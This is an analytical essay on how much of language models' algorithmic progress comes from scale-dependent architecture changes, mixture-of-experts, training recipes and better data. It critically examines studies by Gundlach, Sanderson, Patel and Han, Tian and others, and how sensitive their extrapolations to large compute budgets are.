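Sanderson and colleagues also notice that all of their compute-dependent changes affect attention. They suggest that the largest gains lie in attention, but say the pattern could be spurious. Mixture-of-experts doesn't fit the pattern well, since the experts normally replace the feed-forward layers and leave attention unchanged.

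### What two small models can show

For the tests, Sanderson and colleagues trained versions of nanoGPT, Karpathy's small reimplementation of GPT-2, on a collection of web pages. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs to converge. They counted the steps each variant took to reach the baseline's final loss. If a variant never reached it, they counted the steps the baseline took to reach that variant's best loss.

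Sparse attention and multi-query attention did harm in the smaller model and roughly broke even in the larger one. This matches the pattern Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither change showed a measured gain above 1 at either size. The changes that were supposed to be independent of compute should have given a similar gain at both levels of compute, but their combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80.

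Two such points are too few for a reliable extrapolation. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger one used about 2.2 times as much compute. If the combined gain of the three independent changes kept falling as a power of compute, it would vanish at about twice the larger budget, which isn't credible because developers use these methods in models trained with vastly more. If the gain from sparse attention kept growing in the same way, it would implausibly exceed a thousandfold at 10,000 times the compute.

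The two runs also differ in more than scale. Both models saw the same number of tokens, so the larger one had fewer tokens per parameter. The measurements also contain some noise, since FlashAttention calculates the same result as ordinary attention and should have a gain of exactly 1, but its measured gain was 1.06 in the smaller model. Noise of that size is too small to explain a fall from 3.48 to 1.80.

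The results also contain an inconsistency. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the baseline's 3.542. By the method described, a variant that beats the baseline's final loss must have a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, though its improvement in loss was smaller, with a loss of 3.535 and a gain of 0.93. If the losses are right, sparse attention helped the larger model, perhaps by more than layer normalization, which had a loss of 3.498 and a gain of 1.42. That would make the case for scale-dependence stronger than Sanderson and colleagues claim.

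### How constant are the small gains?

Comparing whole scaling curves gives better evidence for constant gains. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for their modern transformer and 0.089 for the Retro Transformer, which uses older versions of four components. By the formula for two power laws, the modern design's lead grows as C^(0.093/0.089 − 1), or about C^0.045, which is a factor of 1.11 for each tenfold increase in compute and 2.8 over ten orders of magnitude. Because the exponents are rounded, the 2.8 could be anything from about 2.2 to 3.7.

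The measured gain of 1.33 at around 10^15 FLOP would therefore grow to about 2.7 at 10^22. That is a doubling over seven orders of magnitude, while the transformer's lead over the LSTM, extrapolated the same way, more than doubles with every order of magnitude. By comparison, treating the small gains as constant is a reasonable approximation. It is also about as much as the data can support, because a gap of 0.004 could easily come from slightly better tuning of one of the two designs.

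Gundlach and colleagues conclude that none of the four components shifts the exponent much on its own, because all four together do not. That follows only if the components do not offset each other. One gain could grow with scale while another shrinks, and the total would still look constant. Rotary encoding's gain might grow with scale, because its value may depend on the length of the text.

They also ran a scaling study of SGD and AdamW, using the same procedure as for their other transformers. The two optimizers' curves had nearly the same slope, so AdamW's advantage, measured at 1.67-fold in a small model, looks like a fixed factor. However, the SGD runs were noticeably less stable, and their curve bent slightly at the start.

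### Mixture-of-experts, the disputed case

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model hold many more parameters without using more operations per token. Researchers agree that this helps, but disagree about how much and whether the benefit grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that, at every scale, mixture-of-experts models have a gain of 2 over dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They chose 2 as an upper estimate from a handful of earlier comparisons. One study of image models found slightly less than 2, another with equal compute found much less, and a third found more but did not hold compute equal. Gundlach and colleagues say that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may give gains that depend on scale, but these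 methods fall outside the period they study.

Much larger figures come from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They split each expert into G smaller ones and sent each token to G times as many, which leaves the number of active parameters unchanged but lets the router match tokens to experts more precisely. They fitted more than 100 runs with a modified version of the usual loss formula:

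L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, active or not, c is the irreducible loss, and a, b, g, α, β and γ are fitted constants. For the baseline, they trained dense transformers and fitted the standard formula to them, with the same c. From the two fits, they calculated that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much compute, and that above 10^25 FLOP the dense model needs more than 40 times as much.

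The published constants reproduce the first figure quite well. At 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, the mixture-of-experts model should reach a loss of 2.49, and the dense formula needs about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 19 times as much, to reach the same loss. The constants match the second figure less well, giving about 27 times instead of more than 40 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Rounding may account for most of this difference, since tiny changes in the exponents matter a lot at that scale.

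Both figures are extrapolations. The largest mixture-of-experts runs used around 5 × 10^19 FLOP, while the 20-fold saving refers to a dense model trained with roughly 40 times that much compute. The fitted irreducible loss is 0.47, whereas other studies of web text have estimated 1.7 to 1.9. As a result, the formula predicts a loss of 1.37 for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the lowest loss those studies consider possible. Irreducible loss does differ between datasets, but this discrepancy is a good reason to disregard the 40-fold figure.

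A more careful comparison comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study by Ant Group's Ling Team. Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the compute-equivalent gain under another name. They trained more than 300 models, with learning rates, batch sizes and splits between model size and data that they had tuned separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. The gain was larger when a smaller share of the experts was active, and it grew with the budget. For a model with 3.1 per cent of its experts active and experts of about the best size, their fitted law works out as

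gain ≈ 7.2 × (C/10^22)^0.10

This gives about 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22, an increase of about 26 per cent for every tenfold rise in compute.

The law was fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so the 7 is also an extrapolation, but Tian and colleagues checked it with one pair of models. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, with 0.85 billion active for each token, and the dense model has 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, their losses differed by less than 0.01, and Ling-mini-beta had a slightly higher average score across a range of benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). By the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a difference of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to very roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the compute, so the test supports a gain of about 6 to 8.

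That gain holds for models trained on an unusually large amount of text. By the study's formulas, the dense model trained on about three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, and Ling-mini-beta on more than that. With so much text, most of the removable error comes from having too few parameters, and extra experts probably help most with that part. The gain might be smaller if the dense model's compute were split optimally between parameters and training tokens.

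Tian and colleagues give several reasons why their gains are lower than those of Krajewski and colleagues. They say that Krajewski's team used the same hyperparameters in every run, although the best settings change with scale, and activated only one expert in 64 instead of one in 32. The laws also include different variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares six laws, and only the one it proposes combines total parameters, active parameters, data and expert size.

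An earlier study by Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models above a certain size. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both blame that choice, because mixture-of-experts models need more text to do well. The loss of Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, fell more slowly than the dense model's at first and caught up only later. If larger models get no more text than smaller ones, they are increasingly undertrained, so mixture-of-experts models, which suffer more from undertraining, appear to lose value with scale.

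A twofold gain from mixture-of-experts may still be a fair estimate for the models of 2023. DeepSeekMoE, from early 2024, activated 2.8 billion parameters per token and performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, 2.5 times as many. For the better recipes that followed, the evidence suggests a several-fold gain in large runs that grows slowly with compute. Even under Tian and colleagues' law, raising the gain by a quarter takes about ten times as much compute, so the gain from mixture-of-experts depends on scale much less than the transformer's seems to.

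The saving is also limited to operations. Ling-mini-beta has almost three times as many parameters to store as the dense model it matches, and large models of this kind need fast connections between chips to pass tokens to their experts.

### Savings that a count of operations misses

SGD's scaling curve has the same slope as AdamW's, but Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD and batches of more than 128 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 16,000 tokens per step. Tian and colleagues found that the best batch for a mixture-of-experts model grows as compute to the power 0.36 and reaches about 2 million tokens at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The best batch is smaller for dense models, but a limit of 16,000 tokens would still be a serious handicap, because developers use large batches to spread training over many chips. In practice, AdamW's advantage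 could therefore grow with scale even if its advantage in FLOP stays the same.

Normalization has a similar role. RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalization that skips one of its two steps, saved only about 9 per cent of the compute in the small ablation models when both kinds of normalization were placed before each block. But Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules also make training more stable and reliable, which their FLOP figures do not capture. A team can repeat a small run that diverges, but it may not be able to afford a second attempt at its largest one. If the old recipe always diverges above some size, the gain there has no finite value, even though experiments below that size would show only a modest constant saving.

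FlashAttention saves time without changing the number of operations. GPUs calculate much faster than they can move data in and out of their main memory, so ordinary attention spends much of its time waiting for data. FlashAttention does the calculation in chunks so that less data has to be moved. According to Sanderson and colleagues, it runs 2 to 4 times faster than the standard implementation and allows texts about four times as long. In their tests, it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model (a speed-up of 1.3) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one (1.5). They classify it as compute-independent with a formal gain of 1, although the speed-up was bigger in the larger model.

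Someone who rents a fixed number of chips for a month can do more operations with FlashAttention than without it. That increase is usually counted as growth in physical compute rather than as algorithmic progress.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often continue training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Reasoning models are trained this way and write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and a co-author at Epoch AI that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made models much more expensive to run.

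That is one number for one generation of models, so it is equally consistent with a gain that is tenfold at every scale and one that rises from 3-fold for small models to 30-fold for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues say that the effects of reinforcement learning might depend on scale, but their experiments stop at methods from 2023. Sanderson and colleagues also leave out reinforcement learning.

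The gain from reinforcement learning is hard to measure cleanly. LSTMs and transformers can be compared by their loss on held-out text, but reinforcement learning trains a model to produce successful answers, which need not improve its prediction of ordinary text. Researchers have to compare benchmark scores instead, and a reasoning model's advantage may be equivalent to far more compute on mathematics problems than on general knowledge. On some benchmarks a conventional model might never catch up, whatever its size, so the gain would again have no finite value.

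Part of the improvement also comes from the extra compute the model uses while answering. Counting only training compute attributes this part to the algorithm and makes the estimate depend on how much thinking the test allows. The result may depend on how much compute went into pretraining and how much went into reinforcement learning. Comparisons of released models cannot separate these effects, especially because developers often keep training details private.

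A proper test would give base models of several sizes a range of reinforcement-learning budgets and hold answer length fixed. It would then compare them with conventional models, trained with perhaps ten times as much compute or more, to find which ones match. Training those conventional models would be the expensive part, and they would need the same recipe and data as the base models.

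## How much of the gain is data rather than architecture or training recipe?

In small training runs, better data seems to have saved more compute since 2019 than better architectures and training recipes. The most direct experiment found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from everything else, but the two overlap, so the combined gain is only about 15-fold. The experiment's oldest model is a transformer, so its results are consistent with the finding that the move from LSTMs to transformers was the largest single step of the past decade. It is less clear whether data gains of this size hold in much larger runs.

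### Why loss cannot rank datasets

Researchers can compare two architectures by training both on the same text and measuring their loss on held-out text of the same kind. This doesn't work when the two models train on different text, because loss depends on how predictable the text is. A corpus of near-identical web pages, for example, would give a very low loss but teach the model almost nothing.

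Testing every model on one fixed collection helps only partly, because the result also depends on how closely each training corpus resembles the test. A model trained on encyclopedia articles will do better on Wikipedia than on code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* nevertheless proposes loss on a shared held-out set as a common measure for all developers. On OpenAI's own test set, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Both are far below 1.69, the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for their web text, so the two scales are clearly not comparable. A commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that tokenizers and datasets shift the score and that the measure covers only pretraining.

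Studies of data therefore tend to use benchmark scores, which are noisier because most benchmarks contain few questions. Developers can also inflate scores by choosing data that suit the benchmark. Scores can understate what a model has learned, too. *No Second Run* (2026) argues that a model's scores straight after pretraining can level off while it is still acquiring abilities that later training will bring out.

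### Millidge's argument

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, meaning the gains that compute does not explain, is progress in data. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho calls this the best argument he knows for attributing most of these gains to data.

Millidge's main example is the gap between Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training set-ups practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better, which he attributes to data much closer to the tasks people test. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI labs. He thinks recent algorithmic changes such as the Muon optimizer have had a much smaller effect than data, except for reinforcement learning, which itself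 relies on good data.

Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience and gives no detailed evidence. Qwen3's datasets are also larger, so part of its advantage must come from compute. If developers choose data to match the tests, test scores will rise faster than general ability. Millidge accepts this, and compares the recent gains to the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores across generations.

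### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Millidge suggested a simple test: training old and new architectures on old and new data, with compute held fixed. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and J. Han published such an experiment in September 2026. Gundlach and colleagues, who ran no data experiments, cite the result as a sign that newer training data could matter more than their estimate allows.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe, including the architecture, and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from far larger web scrapes, filtered by a trained classifier to keep the useful pages.

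They trained the models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, with the same tokenizer and context length. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they tried several model sizes and picked the one with the lowest held-out loss on that corpus. Loss is a fair measure for this choice because the corpus stays the same. They tuned the peak learning rate on a few configurations and fitted a formula for the rest, except for OLMo-2, where they used the rates its developers recommend. They calculated compute-equivalent gains from scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, instead of from loss.

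At 10^19 FLOP, the gain between 2019 and 2025 was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for recipes, or 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year.

Newer corpora did not always do better. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including medical papers, patents and program code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes's post, points out that Gopher needed only about a tenth of the compute to match two later model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion. It adds that nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains this. Data could account for much of the difference, since Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, while Gopher's developers assembled their own collection, mostly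 of web pages and books.

The size of OpenWebText limits what one can conclude about larger runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, and a run of about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP would use all 9 billion. Larger runs would have to repeat text, so the measured gain over OpenWebText would grow simply because the corpus is small.

### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, based on the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus they trained at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A statistical model that adds one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus explains 88 per cent of the variance in scores.

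If the savings in compute were independent too, they would multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). But the two changes together saved only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

The 88 per cent figure is almost no help in deciding between a 44-fold and a 15-fold gain. Suppose that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, that each year's recipe and corpus add equal steps, and that the overlap between them builds up smoothly. An overlap large enough to reduce 44-fold to 15-fold would then account for only about 3 per cent of the variance across the grid. Even if an additive model fit the scores far better than Patel and Han's does, the product could still be three times too high.

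Extrapolation cannot explain the shortfall, because the 12.0 and 3.7 figures depend only on the first and last years. Patel and Han had to extrapolate the gains for the Pile and the GPT-NeoX recipe, but both belong to the middle years.

Noise is a better candidate explanation for the gap. Benchmark scores vary from run to run, and the grid used only one run per combination, while the scaling curves behind the main figures used at least three. The published error bars put the joint gain between about 11- and 20-fold. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the gap between 44 and 15 is about 2.4 standard deviations. Patel and Han expect the uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars, because they could tune only a few settings. So noise could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

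The rest could come from a recipe gain that grows with compute. Better data let a model reach the reference score with a twelfth of the compute, so the new recipe is then tested in a much smaller run. If Patel and Han measured each change against the 2019 pair, the new recipe cuts the compute needed 3.7-fold on OpenWebText but only about 1.25-fold on UltraFineWeb (15 / 12). For scale alone to explain that difference, the recipe's gain would have to grow as the old recipe's compute to the power 0.44. Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller exponent, about 0.28 on the same basis, for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and almost no growth for later refinements. It seems more likely that cleaner text and better recipes partly solve the same problems, much as the components in the ablation experiments did.

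On the same assumption, data give a 12-fold gain if added first and about a 4-fold gain if added after the recipe. On a logarithmic scale, these are 92 and 52 per cent of the combined gain, so data contribute more than the recipe in either order, though only slightly more in the second.

### One recipe, many corpora

A larger experiment supports the view that data matter a great deal, but suggests that most of the improvement is recent. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the training recipe and compared corpora at budgets from 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Its own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, was built from 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text. After cleaning, it kept the tenth of the text rated highest by a simple classifier trained on examples of good answers and explanations.

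The table shows results for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Corpus | Score after 138 billion tokens | Score after 276 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 | – |
| Dolma-V1 | 35.0 | – |
| RedPajama | 35.3 | – |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 | – |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 | 48.9 |

Doubling the tokens, and so the compute, added 3.2 points for FineWeb-Edu and 4.8 for DCLM-Baseline. At that rate, less than a doubling of compute would close the gap between C4 and RefinedWeb. Switching from RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline is very roughly equivalent to using 3 to 5 times the compute, and switching from C4 to DCLM-Baseline is very roughly equivalent to using 4 to 8 times.

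Gundlach and colleagues summarize the study by Li and colleagues as finding a 10-fold gain for DCLM-Baseline, with most older web corpora within a factor of 3 of one another. The largest savings that Li and colleagues report at the start of their paper are 6.6- and 7-fold. For the 7-fold figure, they compare their model, trained on 276 billion tokens, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion. Their model scored 5 points higher on MMLU. But Llama 2 was trained far past the compute-optimal point, which probably accounts for a factor of nearly 2. The remaining 4-fold or so still includes any differences in recipe.

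The gains from data improvements do not simply add up either. Mixing in sources such as Wikipedia and books raised the scores of models trained on C4 or RefinedWeb but lowered the score for DCLM-Baseline by 1.2 points.

Li and colleagues also checked whether small runs can identify good corpora. Across ten ways of curating data, scores at the three smaller scales correlated closely with scores at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP (0.84 at the smallest of the three and 0.98 at the largest). A developer with little compute can therefore identify the better corpus. The correlation does not show whether that corpus keeps the same compute advantage as runs get larger, because the gaps in score could all widen or narrow together without changing the order.

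### Do data gains shrink with scale?

Patel and Han suspect that their 12-fold figure would be smaller for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor documents take up room that better ones could have used. A large model can fit the poor text and still learn from the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so it would have to train on the corpus about five times.

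Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the idea directly. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the same unfiltered web text and compared each with filtered versions of itself. For the smallest sample they tried five filters, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, with as many passes over the data as helped, and measured each model's average loss on three collections of relatively clean text, a test that should, if anything, favour the filters.

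Filtering gave better results when compute was scarce. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered ones. Models with 330 million or more parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered ones, given enough training. The results for junk text fit the capacity explanation. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, the smallest model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them, except at the highest dose, which it had not finished learning.

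The amount of training compute at which filtering stops helping rises quickly as the supply of text grows. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text beat text filtered with RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs.

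They reach that number with two calculations that imply very different models. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes through the data. The other assumes four passes, which would take about 170 trillion parameters. The largest sample they trained on was 24,000 times smaller than the full pool, so the agreement between the two calculations is not strong evidence for the number.

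Even so, the experiment suggests that the gain from filtering isn't a fixed multiplier. Filtering helps most when a developer has only enough compute to train on a small part of the available text, and helps less once the run is long enough to repeat the filtered text many times. DataComp-LM was in the first situation, as was *TBDFiltering* (2026), in which filtered text clearly beat random samples on eight tasks after 172 billion training tokens. A developer that has nearly used up the public web's text is closer to the second.

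### Could better data make the curve steeper?

The gain from data would grow with scale if better data raised the scaling exponent. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen in principle. Each new example in a random sample adds less information than the one before, because more of it repeats what the model has already learned. Removing redundant examples should therefore make error fall faster with each remaining example.

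They worked this out exactly for a perceptron, a very simple classifier, that learns from the correct answers of another perceptron. If no examples are discarded, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If a fixed fraction is kept, always the hardest examples, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the same power law. Keeping the exponential improvement requires discarding a larger share as the initial dataset grows. Their tests on image classifiers showed signs of the same behaviour.

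That advice seems to contradict Mohri and colleagues, who found that the filter should become looser with scale, but the two papers scale different things. Sorscher and colleagues assume an ever larger supply of raw examples to select from, while Mohri and colleagues hold the supply fixed and increase the compute. Developers who have already collected most of the public web also have a roughly fixed supply, so pruning seems unlikely to give them a steeper exponent.

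*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) finds that methods that score each example separately do badly when they keep 30 per cent or less of the data, where the largest gains should appear. Sorscher and colleagues ran their experiments on images, and nobody has shown a comparable change of exponent in language-model pretraining.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers can also make new training text instead of choosing from existing text. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In his review, Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of BERT, an early transformer, with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Taken at face value, that is a more than 30-fold gain.

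But the figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A developer who has to train the teacher first uses 103 per cent of the original compute, so distillation mainly helps those who can use an existing teacher or who want a model that is cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation and treats it separately from training efficiency. Reinforcement learning raises the same accounting question. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an earlier essay by Patel, describes it as a way of using compute to find good training examples. If an estimate leaves out that compute, the saving appears to come from better data.

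Patel's essay also argues that competitors catch up within months because they can copy data through a public interface but cannot copy training tricks. That is some evidence that data is important, though rivals can also read papers and hire one another's staff. Ho is not convinced that distillation and synthetic data account for the fastest estimates of progress, since several of the studies behind those estimates tried to exclude them.

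Synthetic text may also lose value with scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that paraphrasing a fixed corpus worked better than repeating it for small models with little data, but worse for large models with more data. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and most of their corpora were selected from the same web crawl, so their yearly gain of 1.51-fold comes mainly from selecting better text from a finite stock.

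### Why other studies put architecture first

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the transformer and leave data out of their main total. Both results can be right because the studies measured very different things.

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019–2025 | 2012–2023 | 2012–2023 |
| Starting point | GPT-2, a transformer | LSTM | Published models, many of them recurrent |
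| Measure | Multiple-choice benchmarks | Loss on C4 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank |
| Compute | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP | Up to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 | Whatever each developer used |
| Treatment of data | Varied | Held fixed | Mixed in with algorithms |

Patel and Han start in 2019, so their 3.7-fold recipe gain excludes the step from LSTMs to transformers. The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023 and so leaves out DCLM-Baseline and UltraFineWeb, which seem to have improved on earlier web corpora by more than those corpora had improved on each other. Their upper estimate of a 3-fold gain from data up to 2023 is therefore compatible with a much larger gain by 2025.

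The choice of measure also affects Millidge's argument. Training on math and coding problems can raise benchmark scores a great deal without making a model much better at predicting Wikipedia articles, which is the basis of the 22,000-fold estimate. Data aimed at benchmarks can therefore explain little of that estimate, even if it contributed a lot to the models people use today.

None of these experiments shows whether an LSTM gains as much from UltraFineWeb as a transformer does. If the LSTM gained less, part of the progress that Patel and Han credit to data would depend on the architecture. Adding an LSTM to their grid would test this.

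## Can gains that grow with scale explain the headline figure?

Gains that grow with scale can account for most of the 22,000-fold estimate, but only if trends seen in small training runs hold at much larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to the budget of a notable 2023 model and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold, 6.5 times smaller than the headline figure. Nearly all of this gain comes from the move to transformers and a better split between parameters and training text. The total is very uncertain, because small changes to the fitted curves can make it several times larger or smaller.

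### How the total is built

Gundlach and colleagues multiply three gains at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The 352-fold gain comes from replacing an LSTM with an older transformer whose developers split their compute budget by the rule of Kaplan and colleagues. The 3.7-fold gain comes from correcting that rule. The 2.6-fold gain covers changes assumed to be worth the same at every scale. It is roughly the 1.33-fold gain from four newer transformer components times an assumed 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models. The calculation leaves out data and tokenizers.

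Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their shares in logarithms. A 3,360-fold gain is about 11.7 doublings. The transformer accounts for 8.5 of these (72 per cent), rebalancing for 1.9 (16 per cent) and everything else for 1.4 (12 per cent). The transformer and rebalancing, the two changes that depend on scale, therefore make up 88 per cent of the total.

Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about 20 per cent of the gains, or nearly two years of progress, using a method that could not detect much growth with scale. They added that this estimate might be too low if the transformer had also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

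Nobody measured the transformer's 352-fold gain directly. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the lead of their Retro Transformer, which they had trained with plenty of text, and got about 1,300-fold. They then divided by 3.7 to represent a developer who used the old split. The total includes the 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing, which cancels that division, so doubts about the rebalancing estimate don't affect the total. If rebalancing saved only 1.5-fold, the transformer step would be worth about 870-fold and the total would still be 3,360-fold.

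The 88 per cent also includes some gain that did not need scale, because the Retro Transformer was already about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10^15 FLOP. The growth from 6-fold to 1,300-fold with more compute makes up about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

### Extending the curves by five orders of magnitude

The LSTM's curve is based on runs of 10^16 to about 10^17 FLOP. The largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger. The LSTM's curve has to be extrapolated even further, because an LSTM would need 1,300 times as much compute as the transformer to match it. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment.

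With 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model would have about 380 billion parameters. The fitted curve describes single-layer LSTMs, so all the parameters would be in one layer more than 200,000 units wide. Nobody would build a layer that wide, and the widest one tested had 384 units. The rule from Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, one layer for every 256 units, would instead arrange the same parameters in about 90 layers of 23,000 units each, but there is no evidence about how well that model would perform.

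The result also depends on which transformer's curve is extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues hold the gain from the four newer components constant at 1.33, but the modern transformer's fitted exponent is slightly larger than the Retro Transformer's (0.093 against 0.089). Extending the modern transformer's curve gives a lead of about 3,600-fold over the LSTM, roughly twice what the reconstruction implies, and would raise the total to about 7,200. If 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the LSTM's budget instead of the transformer's, the same two curves give a lead of about 360-fold.

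### How far a small change in slope moves the total

Gundlach and colleagues publish their exponents to three decimal places, which is too few to determine the gain precisely when extrapolating this far. Raising the transformer's exponent from 0.093 to 0.094 doubles the extrapolated gain, and lowering the LSTM's from 0.067 to 0.066 multiplies it by about 2.4. Such small changes have large effects because the calculation raises a ratio of losses to the power 1/0.067, or about 15.

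Both of these calculations exaggerate the problem because they keep the coefficient of the power law fixed. In L − E = A·C^(−a), A is the excess loss that the law would predict for a model trained with a single operation. If a changes and A does not, the line pivots around that point, 16 orders of magnitude below the data, and no longer passes through the measured losses. To avoid this, one can adjust A whenever a changes so that the line still gives the observed loss at a chosen budget, in this case 10^16 FLOP. A change of 0.001 in one exponent then moves the gain by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4.

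The current version of the paper includes a sensitivity analysis that widens or narrows the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, with and without anchoring. Its results closely match a calculation that changes only the LSTM's exponent, as in this table.

| Gap between exponents | LSTM exponent | Excess loss at 10^16 FLOP without anchoring | Total gain without anchoring | Total gain with anchoring |
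|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent wider | 0.0605 | 4.27 | 2.16 million | 35,860 |
| As fitted | 0.067 | 3.36 | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| 25 per cent narrower | 0.0735 | 2.65 | 17 | 485 |

The range without anchoring, from 17 to 2.16 million, can be ignored because it describes LSTMs whose losses at 10^16 FLOP are far from those that Gundlach and colleagues observed. The anchored range is the relevant one, but its ends still differ by a factor of 74.

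A 25 per cent change in the LSTM's exponent is more than six times the statistical error that Gundlach and colleagues give for it, but it barely changes the loss predicted for the largest LSTM. At that model's scale, 10^17 FLOP, the anchored line with an exponent of 0.0735 predicts a loss of 4.74, and the published line predicts 4.78. So if better tuning had lowered the largest LSTMs' loss by less than 1 per cent without helping the smallest ones, the total would be about 485 instead of 3,360.

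Anchoring doesn't remove the other assumption, that both lines stay straight. If the transformer's lead grew only as fast beyond 10^16 FLOP as it did in the speech experiments, the total would be a few hundred.

### What changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the total at 6,930. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 ICML abstract still gives that number.

| | First version | Current version |
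|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM (million parameters) | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Transformer's lead at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer's lead at 2017 budgets | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to transformer with the old split, 2023 budget | 725 | 352 |
| Rebalancing | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Gap to 22,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

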